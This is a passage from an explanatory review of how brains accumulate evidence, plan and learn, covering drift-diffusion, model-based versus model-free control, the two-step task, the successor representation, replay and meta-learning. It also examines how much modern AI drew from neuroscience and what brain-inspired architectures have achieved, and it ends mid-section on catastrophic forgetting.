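Even after an animal has learned what things are worth, it often has to judge what it is looking at from poor evidence, and it has to know which action leads to the thing it wants. A simple mathematical model fits behaviour very well in quick judgements between two possibilities. Researchers agree much less about how brains plan, and the most widely used test of planning in people has serious problems.

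### Accumulating evidence

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots. Most move at random but some move together to the left or right, and the monkey earns a reward for looking in that direction. When fewer dots move together, the monkey is slower and makes more mistakes.

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in the 1970s, explains both effects with one mechanism. The brain keeps a running total x of the evidence, starting from zero. At each instant the total moves a little in the correct direction, at an average rate v (the drift), and also jitters at random. The animal decides when the total reaches +a, the correct bound, or −a, the wrong one. In symbols,

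$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where dW is a random step and σ sets the size of the noise. The chance of a correct decision and the average time it takes are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/\sigma^2}} \qquad \bar{T} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, these give:

| Drift | Bounds | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | ±2 | 98% | 1.93 |
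| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The drift represents the quality of the evidence, and the bound represents the animal's caution. With a drift of 1, doubling the bound raises accuracy by ten percentage points but makes the decision take two and a half times as long. Harder dots that halve the drift make decisions both slower and less accurate. Raising the bound can bring accuracy back to 88%, but the decision then takes four times as long as it did with the clearer dots. Measured reaction times are longer than these because the animal also has to see the dots and move its eyes. If the difficulty never changes, no other rule reaches the same accuracy in less time on average, which is some reason to expect brains to do something similar.

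Much of the neural evidence comes from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex whose neurons fire before eye movements to particular places. During the dots task, their average firing ramps up, and the ramp is steeper when more dots move together. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, a review, describes the temptation to equate this ramp with the model's running total.

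But the average over many trials can be a smooth ramp even if a neuron jumps from low to high firing at a different moment on each trial. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that such jumps described many LIP neurons better than ramps did. One neuron fires too few times in a single decision to settle the matter easily. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare recording one neuron at a time to watching one bird to learn how a flock turns. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from hundreds of LIP neurons at once. A weighted sum of their activity drifted and wandered during individual decisions much as the model requires, and it helped account for both the monkey's choice and its timing. The signal depended on a small subset of the neurons.

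Even a perfect match would not show that these neurons make the decision. Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP in 2016 and found little effect on monkeys' judgements of the dots, whereas silencing an area that responds to visual motion made those judgements much worse. LIP may hold a copy of a total that the brain computes elsewhere, or other areas may take over when LIP is silenced.

The simple model, in which firing climbs to a threshold before a response, does not fit every task either. In the visual search task that *A Multi-Area Stochastic Model for a Covert Visual Search Task* analyses, monkeys found a target without looking at it and reported it by releasing a lever. LIP firing rose and then fell during roughly the last 300 milliseconds before the response. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* explores circuits in which neurons fire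 in turn, passing the accumulated evidence from one group to the next. Drift-diffusion describes the algorithm behind simple two-way choices well, but researchers don't yet know which circuits run it, or whether the same circuits do so in every task.

### Habits and plans

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with illness, and offers the lever again. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about pressing.

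A model-free learner would keep pressing the lever, because its stored value for the lever contains no information about pellets. A model-based learner would predict that the lever leads to a pellet it no longer wants, and stop. Rats given moderate training press much less, as a model-based learner would, but rats given extensive training press almost as much as before.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, combined these results with studies of brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum keep adjusting to the devalued food even after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex and several connected areas makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the change. The brain therefore seems to have two partly separate systems, each able to control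 behaviour without the other.

They proposed that for each action the brain uses the estimate from whichever system is less uncertain. A model-based system makes better use of scarce experience, because anything it learns about one step immediately affects its estimates for every earlier step. But it has to simulate the steps, and in their model each simulated step adds some error. Stored values improve slowly, because a reward affects the values of earlier steps only gradually, but reading them out adds almost no error. Long training therefore favours the stored values.

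The proposal also explains some exceptions. If a rat has two actions that earn two different foods, it gets less experience with each, so planning stays in control even after long training. Going to the food tray also seems to stay sensitive to devaluation, though Daw, Niv and Dayan say the evidence for this is thinner. The tray is only one step from the food, so planning has less room for error. They reproduced this pattern broadly in simulations but did not try to fit the rats' exact rates of pressing.

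### The two-step task

Training people until they form new habits is slow, and each devaluation yields only one measurement. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that separates the two strategies on every trial. A player first picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to one screen, say pink, on 70% of trials and to another, say blue, on 30%. Symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

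The informative trials are those that follow a rare transition. Suppose every option has a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and a win counts as 1. The player chooses A, makes the rare transition to blue, and wins there. In the simplest model-free scheme, the win is credited directly to A, so A's value rises to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5. A player who learns this way should choose A again.

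A model-based player credits the winning symbol on the blue screen, which rises to 0.75, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

$$A: 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$B: 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

This player should switch to B, because B is the better way to reach blue. The whole pattern looks like this:

| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
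|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people each played about 200 trials. As a group they showed both patterns, repeating choices that had led to a win, but less often when the win had followed a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based strategies to each player's choices, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Players varied a good deal, and only ten showed a clear sign of planning.

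The players were in an fMRI scanner during the game, and the prediction-error signal in their ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. It contained more of the model-based kind in people who planned more. If the striatum belonged to a separate model-free system, this signal should have ignored the structure of the game. A simpler analysis, of activity at the start of each trial, was less clear. It showed the effect of the last reward but no reliable effect of planning across the group, though the size of the planning effect varied with people's choices. The blend of predictions in the prediction-error signal resembles the one in the dual-process account of dopamine ramps, but fMRI does not measure dopamine.

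*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) adds causal evidence. When the researchers briefly disrupted a region on the right side of people's prefrontal cortex, the participants' choices shifted towards the model-free pattern. Disrupting the left side reduced planning only in people with poor working memory.

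### What the task really measures

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that some model-free strategies can imitate the model-based pattern, so a player can look like a planner without planning. For example, a player might learn the rule "when blue has been giving rewards, choose B" and follow it out of habit, without considering where B leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* guards against this by using a version of the task that occasionally reverses which choice usually leads to which screen, because a planner can adapt to the reversal while a fixed rule stops working.

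The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who plans carefully with a wrong idea of the rules can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and habit. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that many players misunderstand the game. When the researchers gave players more detailed instructions, their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that small changes to the design can change what even a pure model-free or pure model-based learner would do, so the table above does not apply to every version of the task.

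The brain results are also disputed. Researchers who re-examined them argue that flaws in the analysis probably produced the mixed signal in the ventral striatum. Using methods they consider more appropriate, they found no model-free prediction errors there. If they are right, this would count against the view that the brain always does model-free learning in the background.

This criticism doesn't affect the experiments on rats, which don't use the two-step task. It does considerably weaken the 61% figure, which many later studies treated as a measure of how habitual people are. The task also gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that in the original version a planner earns no more money than a model-free player. If people weigh effort against gain, they might rely on stored values in this task and still plan well elsewhere. *When models matter*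 (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to their environment, and concluded that its demands do guide the balance between planning and stored values. The 2005 proposal compares only how accurate the two systems are, so it would need an extra term for effort.

### Storing where things lead

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a compromise between relying on stored values alone and running a full simulation. For every situation, the learner stores how often it expects to be in each other situation later, and it keeps this separate from what those situations are worth.

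Let r be a list of the rewards in each place and T a table of the chances of moving from one place to another. The value of every place is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step on, and so on. *Reward Bases* sets out the rearrangement that gives the successor representation M:

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r = M r$$

Here I is the table for taking no steps. Each entry of M is the expected number of future visits to a place, with later visits discounted.

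Suppose an animal knows two corridors. In one, room A leads to C and then to E, which holds 10 drops of juice. In the other, B leads to D and then to F, which holds 1 drop. With γ = 0.9, a visit two steps away counts as 0.81. So A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, B is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and the animal prefers A.

Now the experimenter swaps the juice and puts the animal directly into E and F, where it discovers the change. M is still correct, because the corridors haven't changed. The animal only has to multiply M by the new rewards to value A at 0.81 and B at 8.1, so it prefers B without having walked from A or B again.

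Suppose instead that the juice stays where it was but the experimenter swaps the doors, so that C leads to F and D leads to E. The animal starts in C and D, learns the new connections and corrects the entries for both, but its entry for A still predicts a visit to E. It keeps valuing A at 8.1 instead of the correct 0.81 until it walks the route from A again. A model-based learner would get both changes right by chaining the steps together, and a model-free learner would miss both.

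The animal can learn M with a variant of temporal-difference learning. After each move, it compares the visits it had predicted with those it now predicts, and adjusts M to reduce the difference. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that the brain could therefore produce fairly flexible behaviour with much the same machinery it uses for model-free learning. But M describes where the animal goes when it behaves as usual, so it is also a poor guide if a new reward makes an entirely different route worthwhile.

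In two experiments, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017, *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*) tested how people respond to changes in rewards and to changes in the sequence of events. People adjusted their preferences better when the rewards changed than when the sequence did. Neither a pure planner nor a pure model-free learner should show that difference. A pure successor representation doesn't fit either, because people did sometimes adjust when the sequence changed. Combining it with some planning fits better.

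A different explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about transitions between states. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used a similar task, simulated such a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Any such learner will also adapt more readily to new rewards than to new transitions, so this asymmetry alone can't prove that people store the successor representation, M. It is also unclear how people would learn M. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, researchers have often assumed, without knowing, that people do so through temporal-difference learning.

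### Replay in the hippocampus

One way to correct the outdated entry for A would be to imagine travelling the route. The hippocampus appears to do something similar. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so they fire in order as a rat runs down a corridor. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same or reverse order, compressed into a fraction of a second, which neuroscientists call replay.

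Replay could support planning in two ways. The brain might run through possible routes just before choosing one, or rehearse experience during idle moments so that its stored predictions are up to date when it needs them. In the corridor example, replaying A, C and then F would correct the value of A without the animal moving. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* uses simulated spiking neurons to show how a network could learn a successor representation from both movement and replay. This representation is a kind of cognitive map, which engineers have also built into machines.

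The evidence for planning at the moment of choice is mixed. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from rats that had to return to a remembered food well in an open arena. Just before the rats set off, their place cells often fired in a sequence that traced the path they were about to take. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues had shown in 2012 that interrupting the bursts of activity in which such replay occurs made rats worse at a task that depended on remembering where they had just been. But in 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported that, in a maze designed to encourage replay before a choice, replay did not predict where the rat went next. The rats replayed places where they had found reward before and places they had not visited recently.

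Gillespie's results fit better with storing and refreshing memories than with deliberation. They are also compatible with the slower kind of planning, in which replay improves predictions that the animal will use later. To show this directly, an experimenter would have to change a route, block replay of that route alone, and find that the animal fails to adjust. Interrupting all replay, as Jadhav's group did, can't distinguish effects on planning from effects on memory.

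### Learning to learn

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems with the same form. Each problem used two unfamiliar objects, and food was hidden under the same one for several trials. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. Eventually they needed only one trial: if the first object they lifted had food under it, they stayed with it, and otherwise they switched. They had learned how to learn problems of this type, which is now called meta-learning.

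Jane Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed in 2018 that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to learn new tasks from recent experience. In their account, reward prediction errors slowly adjust the connections of the prefrontal network over many related tasks. The network is recurrent, meaning that its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next, and it receives its own last action and reward as input. Its connections come to encode a procedure for using this recent history. The network can then solve a new problem through changes in activity alone, much as a language model can learn within a conversation while its weights stay fixed.

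They tested this by training artificial networks and then freezing the weights. The frozen networks still learned new problems, including a version of Harlow's task. On the two-step task, a network trained by a model-free algorithm made choices in the model-based pattern, and its prediction errors also had a model-based component. This could explain the mixed striatal signal, if that signal is real. The problem that Akam and colleagues identified applies here too, because a network that has done the task thousands of times may have learned a good rule for it rather than a way to simulate consequences.

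Simulations that reproduce known findings are fairly weak support for a theory of the prefrontal cortex. A more direct test came in 2023, when Ryoma Hattori and colleagues blocked a form of lasting synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Mice then failed to improve over many sessions at a task with changing rewards. Mice that were already experts could still adjust their choices from trial to trial under the same block. These results match the theory's prediction that slow learning depends on synaptic change and fast learning does not, although they come from one region and one kind of task.

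### Models that learn from choices

In all this work, researchers start with a theory and check it against choices. An alternative is to train a large network on the choices themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into text and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what each person chose next, and named the result Centaur. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

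A model's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing between two equally likely options scores 0.69. On people whose data it had not seen, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models about 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

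The comparison is somewhat uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody, so no model could give a slow learner a lower learning rate than a fast one. Centaur receives all of a person's earlier choices as input, so its predictions can adjust to such individual differences.

Centaur also did well on modified versions of tasks it had been trained on. Its training data included the two-step task as a story about spaceships, and Binz and colleagues tested it on a version about magic carpets. It scored 0.51, against 0.61 for the usual mixture of model-free and model-based learning (lower is better). When they let it play the game by itself, some of its runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as people's do. Its internal activity also predicted fMRI signals from 94 players better than Llama's did. A conventional cognitive model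 did much worse, but the statistical fit could use only a few internal quantities from that model, compared with thousands from Centaur.

Critics accept Centaur's predictions but reject Binz and colleagues' interpretation of them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought, and that the same method would work on nearly any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that similar outputs do not show that a system thinks like a person, and that Centaur's supporters assume they do without defending the assumption. Both objections seem right if the claim is that Centaur is a theory of the mind. The two-step task gives reason for caution, because the mixture model predicted people's choices well for years even though some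 of those people may have been deciding in an entirely different way.

A good predictor can still help someone find an explanation. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing, and turned its answer into a formula that picks the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follows the best expert. On a measure where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, which showed that the formula left something unexplained. In the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed, people had followed a better expert even though the other product had more good ratings. Blending the two rules instead of switching between them brought the score down to 71.7. The new formula predicts as well as Centaur, and a person can read it.

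In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks small enough to understand. They trained recurrent networks of one to four units on the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice, and compared them with more than 30 standard models. The networks predicted choices better in every animal dataset, and one or two units were usually enough. Because the networks have more adjustable parameters than the standard models (40 to 80 for the smallest networks, against 2 to 10), Ji-An and colleagues scored them only on trials not used for fitting. When they tested the method on artificial learners whose algorithm they knew, the best network matched the true model's predictions and had the right number of internal variables.

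The method needs between 500 and 3,000 trials from each subject, which is more than most people will complete. So for human data, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone and then trained a small one to match its predictions for each person. In one mouse dataset, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350. Across three human tasks with roughly 900 to 2,000 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, though networks of that size are already fairly hard to interpret.

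When there is only one unit, a researcher can plot the change in the subject's preference after each outcome against the strength of that preference beforehand. A constant learning rate produces a straight line, because the learner always closes the same fraction of the gap. Ji-An and colleagues found that the learning rate varied with the animal's current preference, and that its tendency to repeat choices also depended on its state. The standard models had missed both effects. This account is much closer to an explanation than a probability from Centaur, because it describes what the learner stores and how each outcome changes it. However, it is still at Marr's algorithmic level and inferred from behaviour. Researchers would still have to find the same variable in the animal's brain and show that altering it alters the next choice.

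## How much of today's AI came from neuroscience?

Several of AI's founding ideas came from the study of brains and animals, but engineers then developed them mostly without neuroscience. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience, contrary to the common claim that discoveries about the brain have driven AI. The history of individual ideas is more mixed.

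### Neural networks

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the neuron as an on-off device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs worth 1 each and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both are on, which is the logical "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts wanted to explain the nervous system, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes their work as the accidental foundation of AI. In 1945, John von Neumann's 49-page plan for the modern computer cited only their paper, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

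Those networks had no way to learn. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added one in the late 1950s with the perceptron, which adjusts its weights whenever it gives a wrong answer. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) uses the perceptron as its example of neuroscience influencing AI. But Rosenblatt's rule could train only one layer of weights.

Neuroscience supplied the units in neural networks, but the procedure that makes large networks of them useful came from mathematics. Engineers train deeper networks with backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer calculations, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986. Standard backpropagation requires error signals to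 travel backwards through connections of exactly the same strength as the forward ones, and neuroscientists haven't found anything like that in the cortex.

### Convolution

Convolution is probably the best example of a specific neuroscience finding that improved AI. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. What they called simple cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Complex cells responded to an edge at one angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell pools the output of several simple cells.

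Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, explicitly based his neocognitron of 1980 on these recordings. It used alternating layers of units, modelled on simple and complex cells, to recognise patterns. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. A much larger network of this kind won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current boom in deep learning.

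These networks slide the same small detector across the whole image. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 5 by 5 detector fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. Separate weights for every position would come to 576 × 25 = 14,400, but a shared detector has only 25, so it can learn from far fewer examples. The brain can't share weights this way, because a neuron can't copy its connection strengths to a neuron elsewhere in the cortex. Engineers borrowed the brain's layout and added the sharing. Fukushima started from the research on cats, but engineers might have arrived at convolution without it, since a cup looks much the same wherever it is in a picture.

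### Experience replay

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. Using the same design for every game, it reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. It combined a convolutional network with Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action. It also used *experience replay*, which meant storing its most recent million frames and training on random samples from them.

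Replay mattered a great deal. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to the latest frames and loses what it learned before. When Mnih and colleagues removed only replay, the agent's score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) calls experience replay biologically inspired and cites research on the hippocampus. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had introduced the method by 1992 so that a learning robot could reuse experiences that were hard to obtain. Hints of replay in sleeping rats go back to 1989, and Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published much clearer evidence in 1994, after Lin's work.

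In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need replay. If the hippocampus mixes new memories with old ones as it replays them, the cortex can learn the new ones without overwriting the old. They knew about overwriting largely from artificial networks, which psychologists had found to forget one task while learning the next. DeepMind later cited this theory in support of replay, but computer science already had the technique. The resemblance is also loose, because DeepMind's agent is designed to replay memories in random order, whereas the hippocampus often replays them in sequence. Neuroscience probably encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the technique didn't come from neuroscience.

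### Temporal-difference learning and the distributional code

Temporal-difference learning began in the study of animal behaviour and was applied to neurons only after it had been used in computing. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, worked with Andrew Barto around 1981 to extend the Rescorla-Wagner rule to events within a trial. In 1988 he published it as a general method of prediction. The method also had a precursor in computing, Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which adjusted its score for a position towards its scores for later positions. By the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM had used temporal differences to train a backgammon program that played close to the level of the best humans.

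Experiments on animals, not recordings from neurons, helped to produce a successful algorithm, and its match with dopamine recordings was found only afterwards. Chance and colleagues similarly call reinforcement learning more aligned with cognitive neuroscience or psychology, which describe function more abstractly. The algorithm greatly helped neuroscientists by giving them a precise quantity to look for in recordings they already had.

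The idea of a distributional code also passed from AI to neuroscience. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind showed in 2017 that an agent plays Atari games better if it learns the whole range of likely rewards rather than just the average. Dabney and colleagues reported signs of such a code in mouse dopamine neurons in 2020. Because the algorithm came first, it was not a success for neuroscience-inspired AI, though it is sometimes cited as one. At most, the match shows that evolution and engineers can arrive at similar solutions, and it is weaker evidence of that than it looks because the researchers were looking for this particular solution.

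### Attention in transformers

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and their central operation is called attention. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. In "the animal drank because it was thirsty", the network might give "animal" a weight of 0.8 when processing the word "it".

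The workshop report by Zador and colleagues traces the attention mechanism to the way the cortex favours important inputs, but the published record offers little support for this. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation, because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, built an entire network around it, citing its speed on parallel chips and its ability to connect distant words. Some earlier image-recognition systems copied human eye movements, so research on human vision may have had some influence.

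Attention in a transformer also works rather differently from attention in a brain. A brain attends to a few things because it can't process everything, whereas a standard transformer compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons in each round of attention. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" describes transformers as notable for how little they resemble brains, since they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. After the first transformers were built, researchers showed that their attention mechanism resembles some mathematical models of memory, including models of the hippocampus. The resemblance may help neuroscientists, but it played no part in the original design.

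### Counting the citations

Histories can be selective, so a citation count is a useful check. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that neuroscience contributed "surprisingly little" to the machinery and operating principles behind AI's recent achievements. He still wants to widen the connection, because the human brain remains the only system known to have fully general intelligence.

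Two commentaries, both listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, interpret the record more favourably to neuroscience. One argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers shows a substantial presence in the field. In a field growing as fast as AI, however, the number of such papers can easily rise while their share falls. If AI papers increased from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, and brain-inspired ones from 500 to 2,000, there would be four times as much brain-inspired work, but its share would fall from 5% to 2%. The share is more relevant to how much AI depends on neuroscience, though the number matters to someone looking for ideas to use. The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain but, as with attention, a parallel alone doesn't show where a design came from.

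The other commentary argues that citations may underestimate the influence, and proposes tracing it through the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hinton took his first degree in experimental psychology, and Demis Hassabis did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind. Their training may well have affected which problems they chose, and a bibliography would not record that. Citations also miss ideas that have become too familiar to cite. Hardly anyone who uses convolution today cites Hubel and Wiesel. But citations can overstate the influence too, since a paper can cite neuroscience in its first paragraph and never use it again. The commentary's objection is a good one, but it is hard to turn into a measurement, because nobody knows what Hinton would have built without his training in psychology.

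There are firmer numbers for AI's influence on neuroscience. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) examined 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3% of them (26,374) had AI-related terms in the title or abstract. AI developed especially closely with research on neurodegenerative disease, but its tools tended to stay in the subfield that had produced them. The count ends before the recent surge in language models. In August 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that his field had better atlases, tools and models because it had been able to build on AI's advances.

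AI has also given neuroscience some of its theories. In 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues trained an artificial network on a task that monkeys had learned, judging either the colour or the movement of dots depending on a cue. The network suggested how the prefrontal cortex might use the relevant evidence without first filtering out the rest, and its activity resembled that recorded in the monkeys. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's interview with Sussillo, who has worked at Google Brain, Meta Reality Labs and Stanford, presents AI as helping neuroscience in the short term, though neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term.

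### Scale against borrowed structure

Sutton himself wrote the best-known argument against relying on such secrets. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) reviews seventy years of AI and describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping, until a more general method overtakes it by using more computation. In chess, for example, researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton recommends methods that keep improving as computers get faster, chiefly search and learning.

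Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun, set out the opposing programme in 2023 in "Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI". They argued that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI and deserved much more investment. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must move about and cope with the world as well as a real one. In *BI 198 Tony Zador*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Zador suggests that evolution and development could show engineers how to learn from less data.

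In 2019, Zador had given a reason to expect this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring list would be more than 16,000 times too long for the genome. Yet many animals can walk or hunt soon after birth, so the genome must contain compact rules that build a brain prepared to learn the right things. If researchers found those rules, a machine might need much less training. The argument shows that such rules exist in animals, but not that they would help with the problems people want machines to solve.

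These positions conflict less than they seem to. In his essay, Sutton objects to building in what people think they know about a problem, but not to general learning methods drawn from animals, one of which he helped create. He also lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep. The remaining disagreement is about whether more brain-inspired structure would still help when a simpler system gets more data and computation.

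Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google ran roughly that test on convolution in 2020. They cut images into patches and fed the patches, like words, to a transformer with very little built-in knowledge about images. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When it was pretrained on between 14 million and 300 million images, it matched or beat the convolutional networks. So the borrowed structure helped when data was scarce, but enough data made up for its absence.

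Language models have mostly followed Sutton's pattern too. Since 2019 developers have improved them greatly with more computation, data and reinforcement learning, on an architecture that owes little to the brain. Sutton has objected that these models rely too much on text written by humans, so he does not regard them as a clean example. Scale has worked even for walking, which is close to what Zador and his co-authors wanted to test. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues took about twenty minutes to train thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel to walk on uneven ground, then transferred the result to a real robot.

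Some neuroscientists have applied the lesson to their own data. An essay in The Transmitter urges neuroscientists to accept the brain's complexity and train large models on vast amounts of neural recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that researchers are divided over whether models that predict brain responses this way will help anyone understand the brain, much as they are over Centaur.

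Scaling has a weaker record on efficiency. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some 15 trillion word pieces, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because a child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and those are the advantages Zador wants engineers to study. His programme has had only a tiny fraction of the money spent on language models, and today's chips suit large, regular calculations better than brain-like ones, so its lack of comparable results isn't strong evidence that it would fail. Its supporters still have to prove their case by building a recent finding about the brain into a machine and showing that the advantage lasts when the rival system gets more data and computation.

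## What have brain-inspired architectures achieved?

Since 2025, several grods have built working machines based on recent ideas about the brain. Some do well for their size on narrow tasks, but none approaches the leading language models in general ability. In the most closely studied case, the brain-inspired part mattered little.

People who build brain-inspired systems usually start from what current AI lacks. Zador and colleagues name three gaps: AI copes badly with the physical world, stops learning when its training ends, and uses too much energy and data. They doubt that larger models alone will close these gaps. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) has an overlapping list of missing parts, including actions, memory for particular episodes, and a way to build complex ideas from reusable pieces.

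### Learning without forgetting

Unlike people, most AI systems don't keep learning after release, partly because new learning tends to damage old learning. For example, a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights at 0.5 correctly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. It then has to learn to answer 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the network's answer to the old example becomes 1.5. If the trainer alternates between the old and new examples, the weights settle at 1 and 0, and both answers are right.

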